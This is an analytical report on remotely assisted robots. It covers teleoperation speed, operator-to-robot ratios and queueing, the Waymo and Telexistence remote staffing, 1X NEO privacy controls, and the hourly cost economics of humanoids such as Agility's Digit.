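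Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows warehouse goods, works at close to human speed and needs a person only when it can't handle an item, which is rare. But Amazon keeps people out of Vulcan's work area and can arrange the shelves to suit it, while Loki's robots have to deal with whatever office staff leave in the corridor.

When a remote person only gives advice, they never control the robot's body. Waymo's agents work this way. The robot has to detect when it is uncertain, present the problem in a form a person can answer, wait safely and then act on the answer. The person needs only a clear picture and good judgement, and a delay of a second or two does no harm while the robot is standing still.

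Remote advice suits self-driving cars better than today's humanoids. A Waymo car can already drive, so when it gets stuck it usually needs a decision, such as whether to go around a parked lorry. A humanoid may also need a decision, such as which of two bins a damaged box belongs in, but it often fails at the movement itself. Telling it to push a plug in harder is little use if its fingers keep slipping off. Until robots' hands are more reliable, most of their help calls will probably need someone to take control, which is far more demanding than answering a question.

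Remote operators can't fix some failures. Understanding AI reports that humanoid robots from Agility Robotics began falling over when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable. Straightening the leg reconnected it, so a remote operator might have been able to stand the robot back up, but only a technician could stop it from falling again. A robot with a flat battery or a dead network connection also needs someone on site. Premise 2 therefore depends on how often the hardware breaks as well as how often the software meets a situation it can't handle.

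### How teleoperation compares with a person's own hands

On the building site, Ali Pour and colleagues tested two jobs from the US Department of Labor's list of what construction labourers do. In the first, the robot had to pick up a misplaced hand tool, walk about 4 metres and put it in a bin. In the second, it had to grasp a paint roller and cover at least 90% of a sheet of paper. Two operators did each job ten times through the robot, and the researchers also timed them doing the jobs by hand.

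| Job | Operator | Successes | Average time through the robot | Average time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a tool | New to virtual reality | 10 of 10 | 83 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Moving a tool | Experienced | 10 of 10 | 62 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Painting | New to virtual reality | 8 of 10 | 169 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Painting | Experienced | 8 of 10 | 129 seconds | 53 seconds |

On average, moving a tool took 18 times as long through the robot as by hand, and painting took about three times as long. The researchers attribute the larger slowdown in moving a tool to walking and repositioning, since the robot painted mostly while standing still. The painting failures came mainly from a poor grip on the roller.

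These ratios are rough because they come from only two operators and 40 attempts, and a sheet of paper is much easier to paint than a wall. Still, at the painting ratio, a company would pay an operator for more than three hours to get the work a person could do directly in one hour, on top of the cost of the robot. At the tool-moving ratio, it would pay for 18 hours. A company might accept that cost for work that could injure or kill a person, but is unlikely to accept it for tidying up.

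A robot isn't necessarily fast when a person takes over, either. According to Rivière and Denain, autonomous robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, a gap similar to the painting result. This may be partly because robots learn from teleoperated demonstrations, so they start out copying the pace of an operator slowed by a headset that is hard to use.

### What teleoperation reveals about the robot's body

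Teleoperation is also a simple way to test a robot's hardware. If a skilled operator can do a job through the robot, its motors, hands and cameras are good enough for that job, and the missing part is software. If the operator can't, better AI alone may not help.

Understanding AI applies this reasoning to the Optimus robots that served drinks in 2024, concluding that their hardware was good enough to tend bar but Tesla's software wasn't. Physical Intelligence's household challenges are stronger evidence, because its robots later did the jobs without an operator. Holson told Scientific American that people first teleoperated the robots through jobs such as turning a key and spreading peanut butter hundreds of times. The hardware had therefore proved capable of the jobs before any model learned from the recordings.

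In that case, the robots needed training on one lock and one type of sandwich, which is far short of general-purpose AI. A successful teleoperated demonstration shows that a robot's body can do a job, but not what kind of software the robot is missing. It is therefore compatible with both sides of the debate, because narrow training may or may not be enough for the robot to do the job for a paying customer.

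A successful trial is also evidence only about the conditions it was run in. A robot that can serve drinks for an evening may not last a factory shift. Researchers at Stanford and Simon Fraser University built TWIST, a system for controlling a humanoid's whole body, and found that the robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous use. The G1 on the building site also overheated in long sessions. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in July 2026 that operators could run an improved G1 for 5 to 15 minutes before it needed 10 minutes of rest. A robot on that schedule works between a third and 60% of the time, whatever its software. Better control could help a little by putting less strain on the motors, and Ali Pour and colleagues plan to try this, but much of the improvement has to come from better motors and cooling. Hardware also limits Loki's robot,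 which can't tie a rubbish bag because it has only one arm.

Failures are harder to interpret than successes, because the interface may be at fault rather than the robot. An operator who can't feel the object, sees it after a delay and has to steer with their feet may fail at something the robot's body could do easily. The AgiBot experiments in the previous section provide unusually direct evidence. After practice, those robots succeeded far more often on their own than they had with people teleoperating them, so the operators' results understated what the hardware could do.

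The building-site results weakly support the same conclusion. The operator with virtual-reality experience finished both jobs about a quarter faster than the novice on the same robot, so at least some of the slowness probably came from the operator's skill with the controls. The researchers also attribute the lost grips partly to relying on hand tracking alone. A fairer test of a robot's body would keep the robot the same and give operators weeks of practice, touch feedback or a different controller. If their results improve, the interface was limiting them, but if experts keep failing in the same way whatever controls they use, the body is the more likely cause.

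### A remote worker in the living room

1X plans to sell households a humanoid, NEO, that its employees can operate remotely. In "Expert Mode", a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset controls the robot at times the owner has scheduled. The owner can also keep a list of harder tasks for the operator to do, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Even with an operator, NEO can't do everything a human helper would, including much of cooking, because it can't pick up very heavy, hot or sharp objects.

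In its launch statement, 1X presented the remote expert as a backup and said that from the first day NEO would open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. But The Jerusalem Post reports that chief executive Bernt Børnich has acknowledged that remote operators will do most of the work at first. The early evidence supports his account. Fortune (2026) reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when the Wall Street Journal tested it, and that it sometimes falls over. Road to VR reports that NEO struggled even with a person in control, partly because of the headset interface, so the test doesn't settle whether NEO's body is good enough for housework.

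An operator who can load a dishwasher can also see who is in the kitchen. 1X asks early buyers to agree that its operators may look into their homes, both to do chores and to collect training data. In return, owners get several controls:

- An app lets them decide when an operator may take over and what the operator may do.
- They can mark rooms or areas where NEO must not go, and have the software blur people so that the operator can't make them out.
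- They can end a session at any time, and NEO's ears light up blue when an operator may take control, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.

Supporters of remotely operated home robots argue that people already let cleaners, plumbers and electricians into their homes. Kyle Vogt, who co-founded the self-driving company Cruise and now runs a home-robot startup, has pointed to Uber and Airbnb as services that people came to accept despite privacy concerns. The comparison is imperfect because a robot, unlike a plumber, stays in the house all day, with cameras and microphones that a hacker could use. Crowe argues that 1X would have to be open about when a person is in control and protect the operators' anonymity.

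The privacy rules also limit when operators can help the robot. Takeover on failure works best if someone can step in as soon as the robot gets stuck. If NEO jams a plate in the dishwasher at 2 p.m. and the owner has allowed operators only from 9 to 10 a.m., the plate stays there until the owner approves a session or comes home. Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale, on which owners who share more data get a more useful robot. Factories have far less of this problem because managers can give remote operators access for the whole shift.

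1X took orders for 10,000 NEO robots within five days of the launch in October 2025 and promised the first deliveries in 2026. In April 2026 it told customers that some would get their robot that year and others later. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) says the first robots off the production line were going mainly to the company's own staff for testing at home. Families with young children can't take part in the testing programme planned for late 2026. In early November, Koetsier's *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (2026) still described NEO as "upcoming". By early December, no reliable report of a delivery to a customer had appeared.

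There are therefore no customer reviews to compare with the company's promises. The most enthusiastic accounts of living with NEO come from 1X employees, some of whom have taken home only its head. In a video from the company's chief designer, a head that had failed factory inspection sits on some books. Someone asks it to choose a film, and it finds *The Lord of the Rings* on the television and plays it.

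## How many robots one person can support

Remote help saves labour only if one person can look after several robots. Researchers who study how people work with robots estimate how many one person can support from two measurements. The working time is the average time a robot works between the end of one help call and the start of the next. The help time is how long a person then needs to get it going again, including finding out what went wrong.

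### The ceiling

Take a robot that works for 30 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help. Its full cycle lasts 32 minutes and takes up 2 minutes of someone's time, or one sixteenth. If the robots' calls never overlapped, one person could keep 16 of them going. In general:

fan-out = (working time + help time) / help time

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed the measure in 2003, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on commanding swarms of military robots. The 2023 paper takes its terms from a 2005 paper by Jacob Crandall and colleagues, who call the working time "neglect time" and define it as the time a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. By that definition, a robot needs help once it is packing boxes too badly, even if it is still moving.

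A robot under constant teleoperation has no working time, so its fan-out is 1. Once a robot has some working time, better software and better operator controls can raise fan-out equally. Doubling the working time to an hour raises the ceiling from 16 to 31, and so does halving the help time to one minute.

The same calculation works with only the share of time a robot needs a person. XPENG's humanoid needed a person for about a quarter of the time on the whiteboard task, which gives a limit of 4 robots per person. On the toaster task it needed a person for under 5% of the time, which gives a limit of 20 or more. The trials came nowhere near these ratios because each robot had both a supervisor watching for trouble and an operator waiting to take over.

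*Plan or not* (2014) measured fan-out, the number of robots one person can support, in a search-and-rescue exercise where people guided a robot remotely while solving puzzles on the side. Fan-out was 1.66 with a basic robot and 2.30 with one that could plan some of its own actions. Planning therefore cut the share of a person's time that each robot took up from about 60% to 43%, but one person could still support only two robots.

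### Why nobody can reach the ceiling

The formula assumes that each robot calls for help exactly when the person finishes with the previous one. Real calls come at irregular times, so three robots may be stuck at once and then none for 15 minutes.

Suppose one person looks after 10 of the robots in the example instead of 16. The calls keep that person busy for 10/16 of the time, or about 62%. In the simplest model of a queue, if *u* is the share of time the person is busy, the average wait is:

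wait = help time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

With 10 robots, the average wait is about 3.3 minutes, longer than the repair itself, and roughly one call in ten waits more than 10 minutes. With 15 robots, the average rises to half an hour.

The model assumes that calls arrive independently, at random and at a steady average rate. It also assumes that most calls are short and a few are long, and that the person answers them in order, never takes a break and loses no time switching between robots.

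Some of this is too pessimistic. A robot that is already waiting can't call again, so calls become less frequent when the person is busiest. Allowing for that cuts the average wait with 10 robots to 1.9 minutes, and each robot then works 88% of the time. The wait would also be shorter if every call took exactly two minutes. But the ceiling is still too high. With 16 robots, the corrected model has about three stopped at any moment, and each robot works only 80% of the time, compared with the 94% that the formula implies.

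Sharing staff helps far more. If 10 people look after 100 robots between them, each person is still busy about 62% of the time, but the average wait in the simple model falls from 3.3 minutes to about 4 seconds. This is because a call has to wait only when all 10 people are busy, rather than whenever one particular person is. That happens to about one call in eight, and somebody then finishes about every 12 seconds.

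A company with thousands of robots can therefore give much better service per operator than one with a dozen, but only if any operator can help any robot. If ten customers use their robots for ten different jobs and each operator has learned only one job, the company again has ten separate queues and a wait of 3.3 minutes.

How much the wait for help matters depends on the job. A robot that stacks boxes overnight can make up a few lost minutes by morning, but one that feeds a part to a production line every minute would hold up the rest of the line.

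### Attention, fatigue and everything failing at once

People also lose track of what each robot is doing. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes user studies by Olsen and Wood, in which people sent simulated robots to search an area. Returns diminished beyond about eight robots, though Olsen and Wood thought the limit depended heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites work in which one operator commanded 8 to 12 robots.

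Those robots only had to travel to a destination. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) is closer to a humanoid's work because its robots had to push objects aside to reach something in a crowded space. A person occasionally guided the planning software. When one person guided four robots at once, 20 attempts needed at most 25 minutes of that person's time instead of 100. However, the robots succeeded less often, and planning took slightly longer because the software sometimes had to wait for the person.

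An operator who switches to another robot needs time to understand its situation. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone fleets, allowed five seconds for this each time a drone needed help, plus 33 seconds if the pilot had to steer it out of trouble. Each drone needed help about every 263 seconds, so one pilot could have supported at most about seven drones if every call had required manual steering. Many calls were simpler, and the study tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15. Five seconds is probably too little for a humanoid, whose operator has to take over two arms and a set of fingers in the middle of a job.

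Support staff need breaks and time off, so a company can need several times as many employees as it has on duty. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) describes 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from the desk, for the people who assist Aurora's driverless trucks. The shuttle company May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Staffing one desk around the clock takes at least 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks.

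The queue example is most misleading when one event affects many robots. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go, a rule Waymo had introduced when its fleet was smaller. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company suspended its service in the area.

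Some of the stuck cars were also blocking others, according to an analysis from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Staff may have needed to free them in a particular order, which is hard if the system treats the cars' requests as unrelated.

If all 100 robots in the example called for help at once, 10 people would need 20 minutes to clear the backlog, and the average wait would rise from 4 seconds to 9 minutes. A faulty software update, a failed wireless network, or a supplier changing its cartons everywhere on the same day could cause this in a humanoid fleet. The robotaxi company Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take cars out of service when demand gets too high. A factory that depends on its robots for every shift can't do that as easily.

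### Shelf-stocking arms in Japan

The Tokyo company Telexistence runs probably the best-known business that pairs object-handling robots with remote helpers abroad. Its machines are robot arms, not humanoids. Each works in the back room of a convenience store, where its one job is to restock refrigerated shelves with bottles and cans. When a can falls over, someone in Manila puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to make the arm pick it up.

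The news site Rest of World, in an extract carried by Human Progress, found that about 60 people in a Manila office monitored and controlled the robots day and night. The robot arms were in more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson stores. Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan's robots as AI jobs move offshore*, which summarises the same reporting, adds that the robots need help about 4% of the time and that each person handles up to 50 at once. The operators earn roughly $250 to $315 a month, about as much as a call-centre agent, or about $1.40 to $1.80 an hour for a 40-hour week.

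These figures are hard to reconcile. Telexistence estimates that a busy store restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day. If every store restocks 1,000 and "4%" means 4% of drinks, each arm needs help 40 times a day, and 300 arms need help 12,000 times. If all 60 people work eight hours every day, they have 2.4 minutes for each intervention. But if each person on duty looks after 50 arms, only six people are on duty at a time, and they have about 43 seconds.

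The six would have 43 seconds per call only if they were never idle. To be busy only 62% of the time, as in the queue example, they would have to finish each call in about 27 seconds. That may be long enough to deal with a toppled can, since the arm doesn't have to walk, but it leaves little time to put on a headset and look around.

Keeping six people on duty around the clock would also take a staff of about 25, not 60. The simplest explanation is that 50 is the most one person monitors in a quiet hour, rather than the average. Many stores may also sell fewer than 1,000 drinks a day, and some of the 60 may have other duties.

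The 4% could instead be a share of time, which would limit each person to 25 arms. One person could then support 50 only if the arms stood idle for at least half the day. Telexistence has also given a lower failure rate. Nvidia, which supplies the arm's computing hardware, reports that the arm restocks drinks automatically more than 98% of the time. At a 2% failure rate, the staff would have twice as long for each call, but there would still be a gap between 4.8 minutes and 86 seconds.

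The gap determines whether the robots save labour at all. Telexistence said each arm replaces one to three hours of shop work a day, according to a Bloomberg report that the South China Morning Post ran as *Robot shelf-stackers replace human workers at FamilyMart stores in Japan*. Sixty people working eight hours a day supply 1.6 hours of remote labour per store. At that rate, the arrangement moves much of the work to the Philippines, where wages are lower, and in the least busy stores it may take more human time than before. With 50 arms per person, remote labour falls to 29 minutes per store, and the robots do most of the work.

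FamilyMart pays a monthly fee that covers the arm, its maintenance and the remote help, so the store doesn't need to know which is true, but anyone applying the example to humanoids does. The arm also has an easier job than most humanoids would. Bottles and cans are rigid and come in known shapes, the shelves don't move, and an arm fixed in place can't fall over. If the arm needs help with one drink in 25, a robot with varied work will probably need help more often, and each call will probably take longer.

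Telexistence is also developing a humanoid for convenience stores in a separate project with Seven-Eleven Japan, which has more than 20,000 stores. Telexistence hopes to build on the data-collection system it already runs through its drink-stocking robot.

### Waymo's remote staff

In February 2026, Waymo had 43 cars for each of its about 70 remote agents on duty, including cars that were parked or charging. The fleet drove more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If moving cars averaged 15 to 20 miles an hour, between 1,200 and 1,600 were moving at a time, or 17 to 23 per agent.

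Ridership gives another check. Waymo provided over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each of the 70 people on duty. Staff can therefore spend at most 1.8 minutes on the average ride, including idle time. The true figure must be well below that, because some of them deal with collisions, police and towing.

Each of Waymo's remote agents can support many cars because requests are short and shared among the staff. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that a request goes to any available agent with the right certification, who answers within seconds and returns to the pool. Requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car keeps working on the problem while it waits, and in the vast majority of cases it finds the answer before the agent does.

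The fan-out formula doesn't account for that last feature, because it assumes that a robot is stuck until someone helps. A robot whose fingers have slipped off a plug may be able to try again, but if it keeps failing at the movement, it is less likely to recover without help than a car that has paused to check whether a lane is closed.

No newer staffing figure seems to be public. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that the fleet has grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars. Dividing that by the February staff count would be unreliable, since Waymo may have hired more people. However, the company says that requests per mile have fallen and expects them to keep falling.

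Ratios elsewhere can reflect regulation as much as ability. Human Progress reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis, though they have since relaxed the rule. Waymo says the 70 are a "relatively small portion" of its support staff, which also includes mechanics, cleaners and depot workers. Humanoids would also need people on site, whom fan-out does not count.

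### What the companies wouldn't disclose

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven American self-driving companies how their remote assistance worked. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, sets out the answers. Every company refused to disclose how often its vehicles need help. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate how long a car drives between calls for help, so they can't tell how close operators are to their limit, even though they can count how many cars share each one.

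Waymo said that disclosing how often its cars request help would reveal trade secrets, and that the raw number of requests isn't a useful measure because the cars resolve most of them alone. The second argument is a fair objection to judging the cars' driving by that number, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of requests that a person had to answer.

The companies were more open about where their staff work and how long a signal takes to travel one way between vehicle and person.

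| Company | Where the remote staff work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 milliseconds from the US, 250 from the Philippines |
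| Zoox | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Markey's office treats the longer delays as a danger and singles out Waymo, the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. An extra tenth of a second probably matters little when an agent is advising a car that can brake and steer by itself, because the agent takes seconds to read the question. It would matter more if the agent were steering the car, which Tesla allows as a last resort, at no more than 10 miles an hour.

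The quality of the advice seems a more serious concern. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after an agent gave the car wrong information, although the companies said their cars would ignore a dangerous suggestion. A company that raises its fan-out by hurrying its staff could expect more such mistakes. In a warehouse, a robot might send a customer a damaged box because someone with 40 seconds to look at it pressed the wrong button.

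Motional gave one of the few figures on why autonomous cars call for remote help. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that share fell to about 6% after software improvements. This is decent evidence that developers can remove a common reason for calls, but it doesn't show that the cars call less often overall, because Motional disclosed only the share.

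### What self-driving cars suggest about the timetable

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to go from a good demonstration to a service with few calls for help. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led the Google project that became Waymo, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son, who would be old enough to drive in four and a half years, would never need a driving licence. A year later Ford promised to mass-produce cars with no steering wheel by 2021. John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, expected autonomous cars to provide most of the company's rides within five years, and car ownership to be as outdated as the DVD by 2025.

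None of this happened on time, and buyers still can't get a car that drives itself everywhere, but Waymo now runs a large business. It served six American cities in February 2026. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 in September, and Herger counted 15 metropolitan areas in October. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed about 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone in September. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the cars still meet situations for which they have no scripted response.

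Both sides of the humanoid debate can cite this history. Waymo reached this size without general-purpose AI by combining software that does one job with people who handle the exceptions, much as the six premises require. But it took more than a decade after the early demonstrations, and the small remote staff came at the end. Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins, roboticists quoted in Understanding AI, think teaching robots to handle objects now feels the way self-driving did in 2015. If they are right, companies that expect one person to support dozens of humanoids within a couple of years are repeating Urmson's mistake.

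In some ways, the comparison with Waymo makes humanoids look easier to support than they are. Every Waymo ride needs the same skill, on roads built to common standards where other drivers follow mostly the same rules. Waymo can use that skill in a new city, and the same staff can handle requests from all its cities. A humanoid company may have one customer whose robots pack phones and another whose robots sort laundry, and each task requires different training for the robots and for the people who help them.

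Handling objects also requires contact, which driving mostly avoids. A car that needs help can usually slow down or pull over while it waits. A humanoid that stops halfway through lifting a full tray is still holding it, and if the robot has legs, it needs power to stay upright. Someone may then have to control its arms for a minute or two. If the average call takes two minutes instead of ten seconds, the same number of calls requires 12 times as much staff time.

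In other ways, humanoid robots may be easier to deploy than Waymo's cars were. A dropped box rarely kills anyone, so a warehouse can accept a failure rate that would keep a car off the road. An employer can also fence off the robot, control the lighting and choose what arrives on the conveyor, while Waymo has no such control over city streets. Waymo needed years to make its cars safe around the public before it could remove the driver, but a robot in an enclosure can start work while it still needs human help several times an hour, provided someone is willing to pay for that help.

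## What an hour of robot work costs, and when a cheaper machine wins

A customer deciding whether to pay for a robot and its helpers will compare the bill with the cost of a worker. The robot's hourly rate isn't enough for that comparison, because a robot may get only half as much done in an hour as a person. The useful figure is the cost of a human-equivalent hour, the amount of work a person would do in one hour:

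cost = (fixed cost per hour + operator wage / robots per operator) / speed + failure cost

The fixed cost covers the robot's purchase, installation, upkeep and energy, spread over the hours it works. A $100,000 purchase price adds $10 to the cost of each hour if the robot works 10,000 hours before it wears out, and $5 if it works 20,000. Energy is usually the smallest item. A robot that draws 500 watts uses 7.5 cents of electricity an hour at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

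Each robot's hourly cost includes a share of the operator's wage, which is the wage divided by the number of robots that person looks after on a normal shift. That number is lower than the number one operator could handle in theory. An operator who earns $20 an hour and looks after ten robots adds $2 to the hourly cost of each.

Speed is the robot's output as a share of a person's. At half speed, the fixed cost and the operator's pay for each unit of work double. Waiting for help also lowers speed. Each of the ten robots in the earlier queue example worked 88% of the time, so at half a person's pace while working, its output would be 44% of a person's.

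The failure cost is the number of failures in a human-equivalent hour multiplied by the cost of each. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates for the version of Amazon's Vulcan robot that puts goods on warehouse shelves. It dropped items in 3.8% of 100,000 attempts and damaged items in 0.24%. Amazon's staff stow about 243 items an hour, and the robot needs about 280 attempts to stow that many. In a human-equivalent hour, it would therefore drop about 11 items and damage about 0.7.

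If a worker paid $20 an hour spends 30 seconds picking up each dropped item, the drops cost less than $2. Damage is far less frequent, but it costs about $14 if each damaged item costs $20. Amazon's engineers say that even a low rate of damage can make such a system unviable. People damage goods too, so only the damage beyond what they would cause counts against the robot.

### Fewer help calls or a faster robot

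Suppose a robot has a fixed cost of $15 an hour and never breaks anything. The cost of a human-equivalent hour then depends on the operator and the speed:

| Robots per operator | Operator's hourly wage | Speed relative to a person | Cost of a human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 | Half | $70.00 |
| 10 | $20 | Half | $34.00 |
| 50 | $20 | Half | $30.80 |
| 1 | $1.85 | Half | $33.70 |
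| 10 | $20 | Full | $17.00 |

Going from one robot per operator to ten saves $36 an hour, but going from ten to fifty saves only $3.20 more, and robots that never needed help would save just another 80 cents. With ten robots per operator, raising their speed from 50% to 60% of a person's saves $5.67, and cutting their fixed cost from $15 to $10 saves $10. Once about ten robots share an operator, the owner therefore gains more from faster work or cheaper installation than from fewer requests for help. Better software may still deliver those gains, since a robot that fumbles less also finishes sooner.

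An operator on $1.85 an hour earns slightly more than Telexistence's remote staff in Manila. A robot that needs such an operator full-time costs about the same as one that shares a $20-an-hour operator with nine other robots, so low wages can substitute for a good deal of autonomy. An employer also pays for offices, equipment and managers, but even if these doubled the operator's cost, the total would rise only to $37.40.

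However, half speed is optimistic for a robot under continuous teleoperation. The building-site robot painted at about a third of a person's speed and moved tools at an eighteenth. With the $1.85 operator, a human-equivalent hour would cost about $51 at the painting speed and $303 at the tool-moving speed. The machine alone would account for $45 and $270 of those totals. Because most of the money goes on the machine, low wages can make up for poor autonomy but not for a slow robot.

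### What Agility charges for Digit

Published estimates of what a real robot costs per hour vary widely. Minevich (2026), in *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, lists $2 from the consulting firm Roland Berger, $10 to $12 from the bank JPMorgan, and more than $35 from reports on early deployments. Roland Berger's figure covers running costs such as energy, software and scheduled maintenance, but not the robot itself. The other differences come largely from different assumptions about how many hours the robot will work.

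Agility Robotics has published the most detailed figures for a humanoid. It makes Digit, a legged robot that carries bins in factories and warehouses, and it had to file its business plan with the US securities regulator before joining the stock market in November 2026. According to Dynamo, an investment firm, the plan offers customers a choice between buying and leasing:

| | Purchase | Lease |
|---|---|---|
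| Robot | $200,000 | Included |
| Deployment | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Yearly payment | $36,000 for software and maintenance | $102,000 for everything |
| Total over five years | $400,000 | $535,000 |
| Cost per hour at 120 hours a week | $13 | $17 |
| Cost per hour at 40 hours a week | $38 | $51 |

On these terms, leasing is cheaper for a customer who stops using the robot within about three years, so the lease suits a company that isn't sure the robot will work. The Robot Report notes Agility's warning that actual prices and working hours may differ.

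Agility compares Digit with a worker who costs $30.50 an hour including benefits. A bought Digit becomes cheaper than that worker at about 50 hours of work a week, and a leased one at about 68, according to *A warehouse robot's sticker price promises $2 an hour of labor* (Rojas, 2026). A factory that runs a single shift would therefore lose money whether it bought or leased the robot.

These thresholds assume that Digit gets as much done in an hour as a person. Rojas notes that Agility hasn't published how many bins Digit moves in an hour, and other evidence suggests that humanoids are slower. JPMorgan estimates that about two humanoids match one worker, and the Chinese maker UBTech has said its humanoids are 30% to 50% less efficient than people, according to Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots*. At half speed, a purchased Digit would have to work 101 hours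 a week to beat the worker on cost. A leased one would have to work 135 hours, more than the 120 in Agility's plan.

Even 120 hours a week, or two ten-hour shifts a day for six days, is ambitious. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* reports that Digit worked two four-hour shifts a day, with a break to recharge, at the German car-parts maker Schaeffler's factory in South Carolina. Over five days that is 40 hours, a third of the planned total. Agility's plan, however, describes a newer model that can run longer. One customer with ties to Agility has ordered 1,000 of the newer robots for $300 million, due to ship in 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). That is $300,000 per robot, so the order probably includes some software and maintenance.

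Agility earlier put Digit's cost at $10 to $25 an hour, in a factory where an entry-level job pays $20. At the purchase terms in the filing, a customer would have to run the robot 62 hours a week to bring its cost down to $25 an hour, and 154 of the week's 168 hours to bring it down to $10.

Agility also says a customer could earn back the purchase price in 1.1 years. Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026) explains that the company divides the $200,000 price by the roughly $190,000 of labour that Digit would replace in a year of 120-hour weeks. This calculation leaves out the deployment fee and the yearly $36,000. With both included, and wages rising 5% a year as Agility assumes, payback takes about 1.4 years, or about 3.4 years if Digit works at half human speed. If Digit worked only 40 hours a week, the customer wouldn't recover the money within the robot's five-year life, even at full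 human speed.

Nobody knows yet whether a Digit can last five years at 120 hours a week, which is about 31,000 hours. By the time of the filing, all the Digits at customers' sites had together worked about 65,000 hours, or roughly two planned lifetimes. If a robot wore out halfway through the five years, its hourly cost would rise from $13 to $20.

The prices also leave out some human labor. According to Wilkins in *Call The Sitter*, a contractor for Agility watched Digit during its eight-hour day at Schaeffler. If a contractor earned $20 an hour and watched only one robot, the cost of a leased Digit on a single shift would rise by $20 to $71 an hour. Agility may absorb this expense to win early customers, but the expense would still have to fall before a fleet of robots like Digit could be profitable.

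### The cost of getting a robot started

Agility's deployment fee adds only a tenth to Digit's price, which is low for the industry. Understanding AI reports that a robot's purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of putting it to work. Digit may be unusually easy to install, since Agility's engineers map the building and then specify the details of each job, such as where to collect a bin and where to leave it. But you can't tell from a fixed fee how much work those engineers do, or what the customer spends on barriers and rearranging the floor.

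A Chinese deployment suggests that the engineering work can be considerable. Huxiu reports that engineers from the robot maker Robotera spent about six months at a postal centre in Shenzhen before its robots, which started at about 100 parcels an hour, reached 1,200. The robots had handled 600 an hour in the company's laboratory tests, which lacked the postal centre's dim light, reflections, soft bags and odd-shaped parcels.

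If two engineers worked on this full-time for six months at $10,000 a month each, the work would cost $120,000, or $20,000 for each of the six robots at the site. If the same work prepared 100 robots, it would cost $1,200 per robot. A company can therefore spread the cost over many robots doing the same job, but has to pay it again whenever a customer needs a different job done.

### A robot in the home

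1X charges $20,000 for NEO, or $499 a month with a six-month minimum, and the robot runs for about four hours on a charge (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). A purchased NEO would cost about $11 a day if it lasted five years without repairs, and a rented one costs about $16 a day. If the robot did as much housework each day as a person does in an hour, the household would pay $11 to $16 per human-equivalent hour, before counting the cost of any remote operator.

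Short running hours and low speed matter less in a home than in a factory. The owner needs only an hour or two of work a day. A robot that works while its owner is out only has to finish before they return, so Rivière and Denain think it could be five times slower than a person without losing its value.

Rivière and Denain also estimate how long a $20,000 robot would take to pay for itself. A professional cleaner in the United States charges an average of $175 a visit, so a household with a weekly cleaner spends about $9,100 a year. A robot that replaced every visit would pay for itself in a little over two years. If the cleaner still came every other week, that would take more than four years. The estimate assumes a robot that can clean and fold laundry by itself with better than 90% reliability, which nobody sells yet.

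A home robot is much harder to run profitably if it needs a remote operator. If 1X spent a customer's entire $499 monthly fee on an operator earning $20 an hour, it could pay for about 25 hours a month, or 50 minutes a day, with nothing left to cover the robot. At a third of human speed, the robot would do in those 50 minutes what a person does in about 17. The same money would pay for nine hours a day from an operator earning $1.85 an hour. So a home robot that relies on teleoperation is viable only if its operators earn very low wages or its customers rarely ask for help.

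Most households don't have a weekly cleaner to replace, either. Prof G Media cites a survey in which 60% of American adults had no interest in a robot that helps with housework. Of those who did want one, only 30% would pay more than $1,000. For people who do their own cleaning, a robot saves time rather than money, and many apparently value that time at far less than $20,000.

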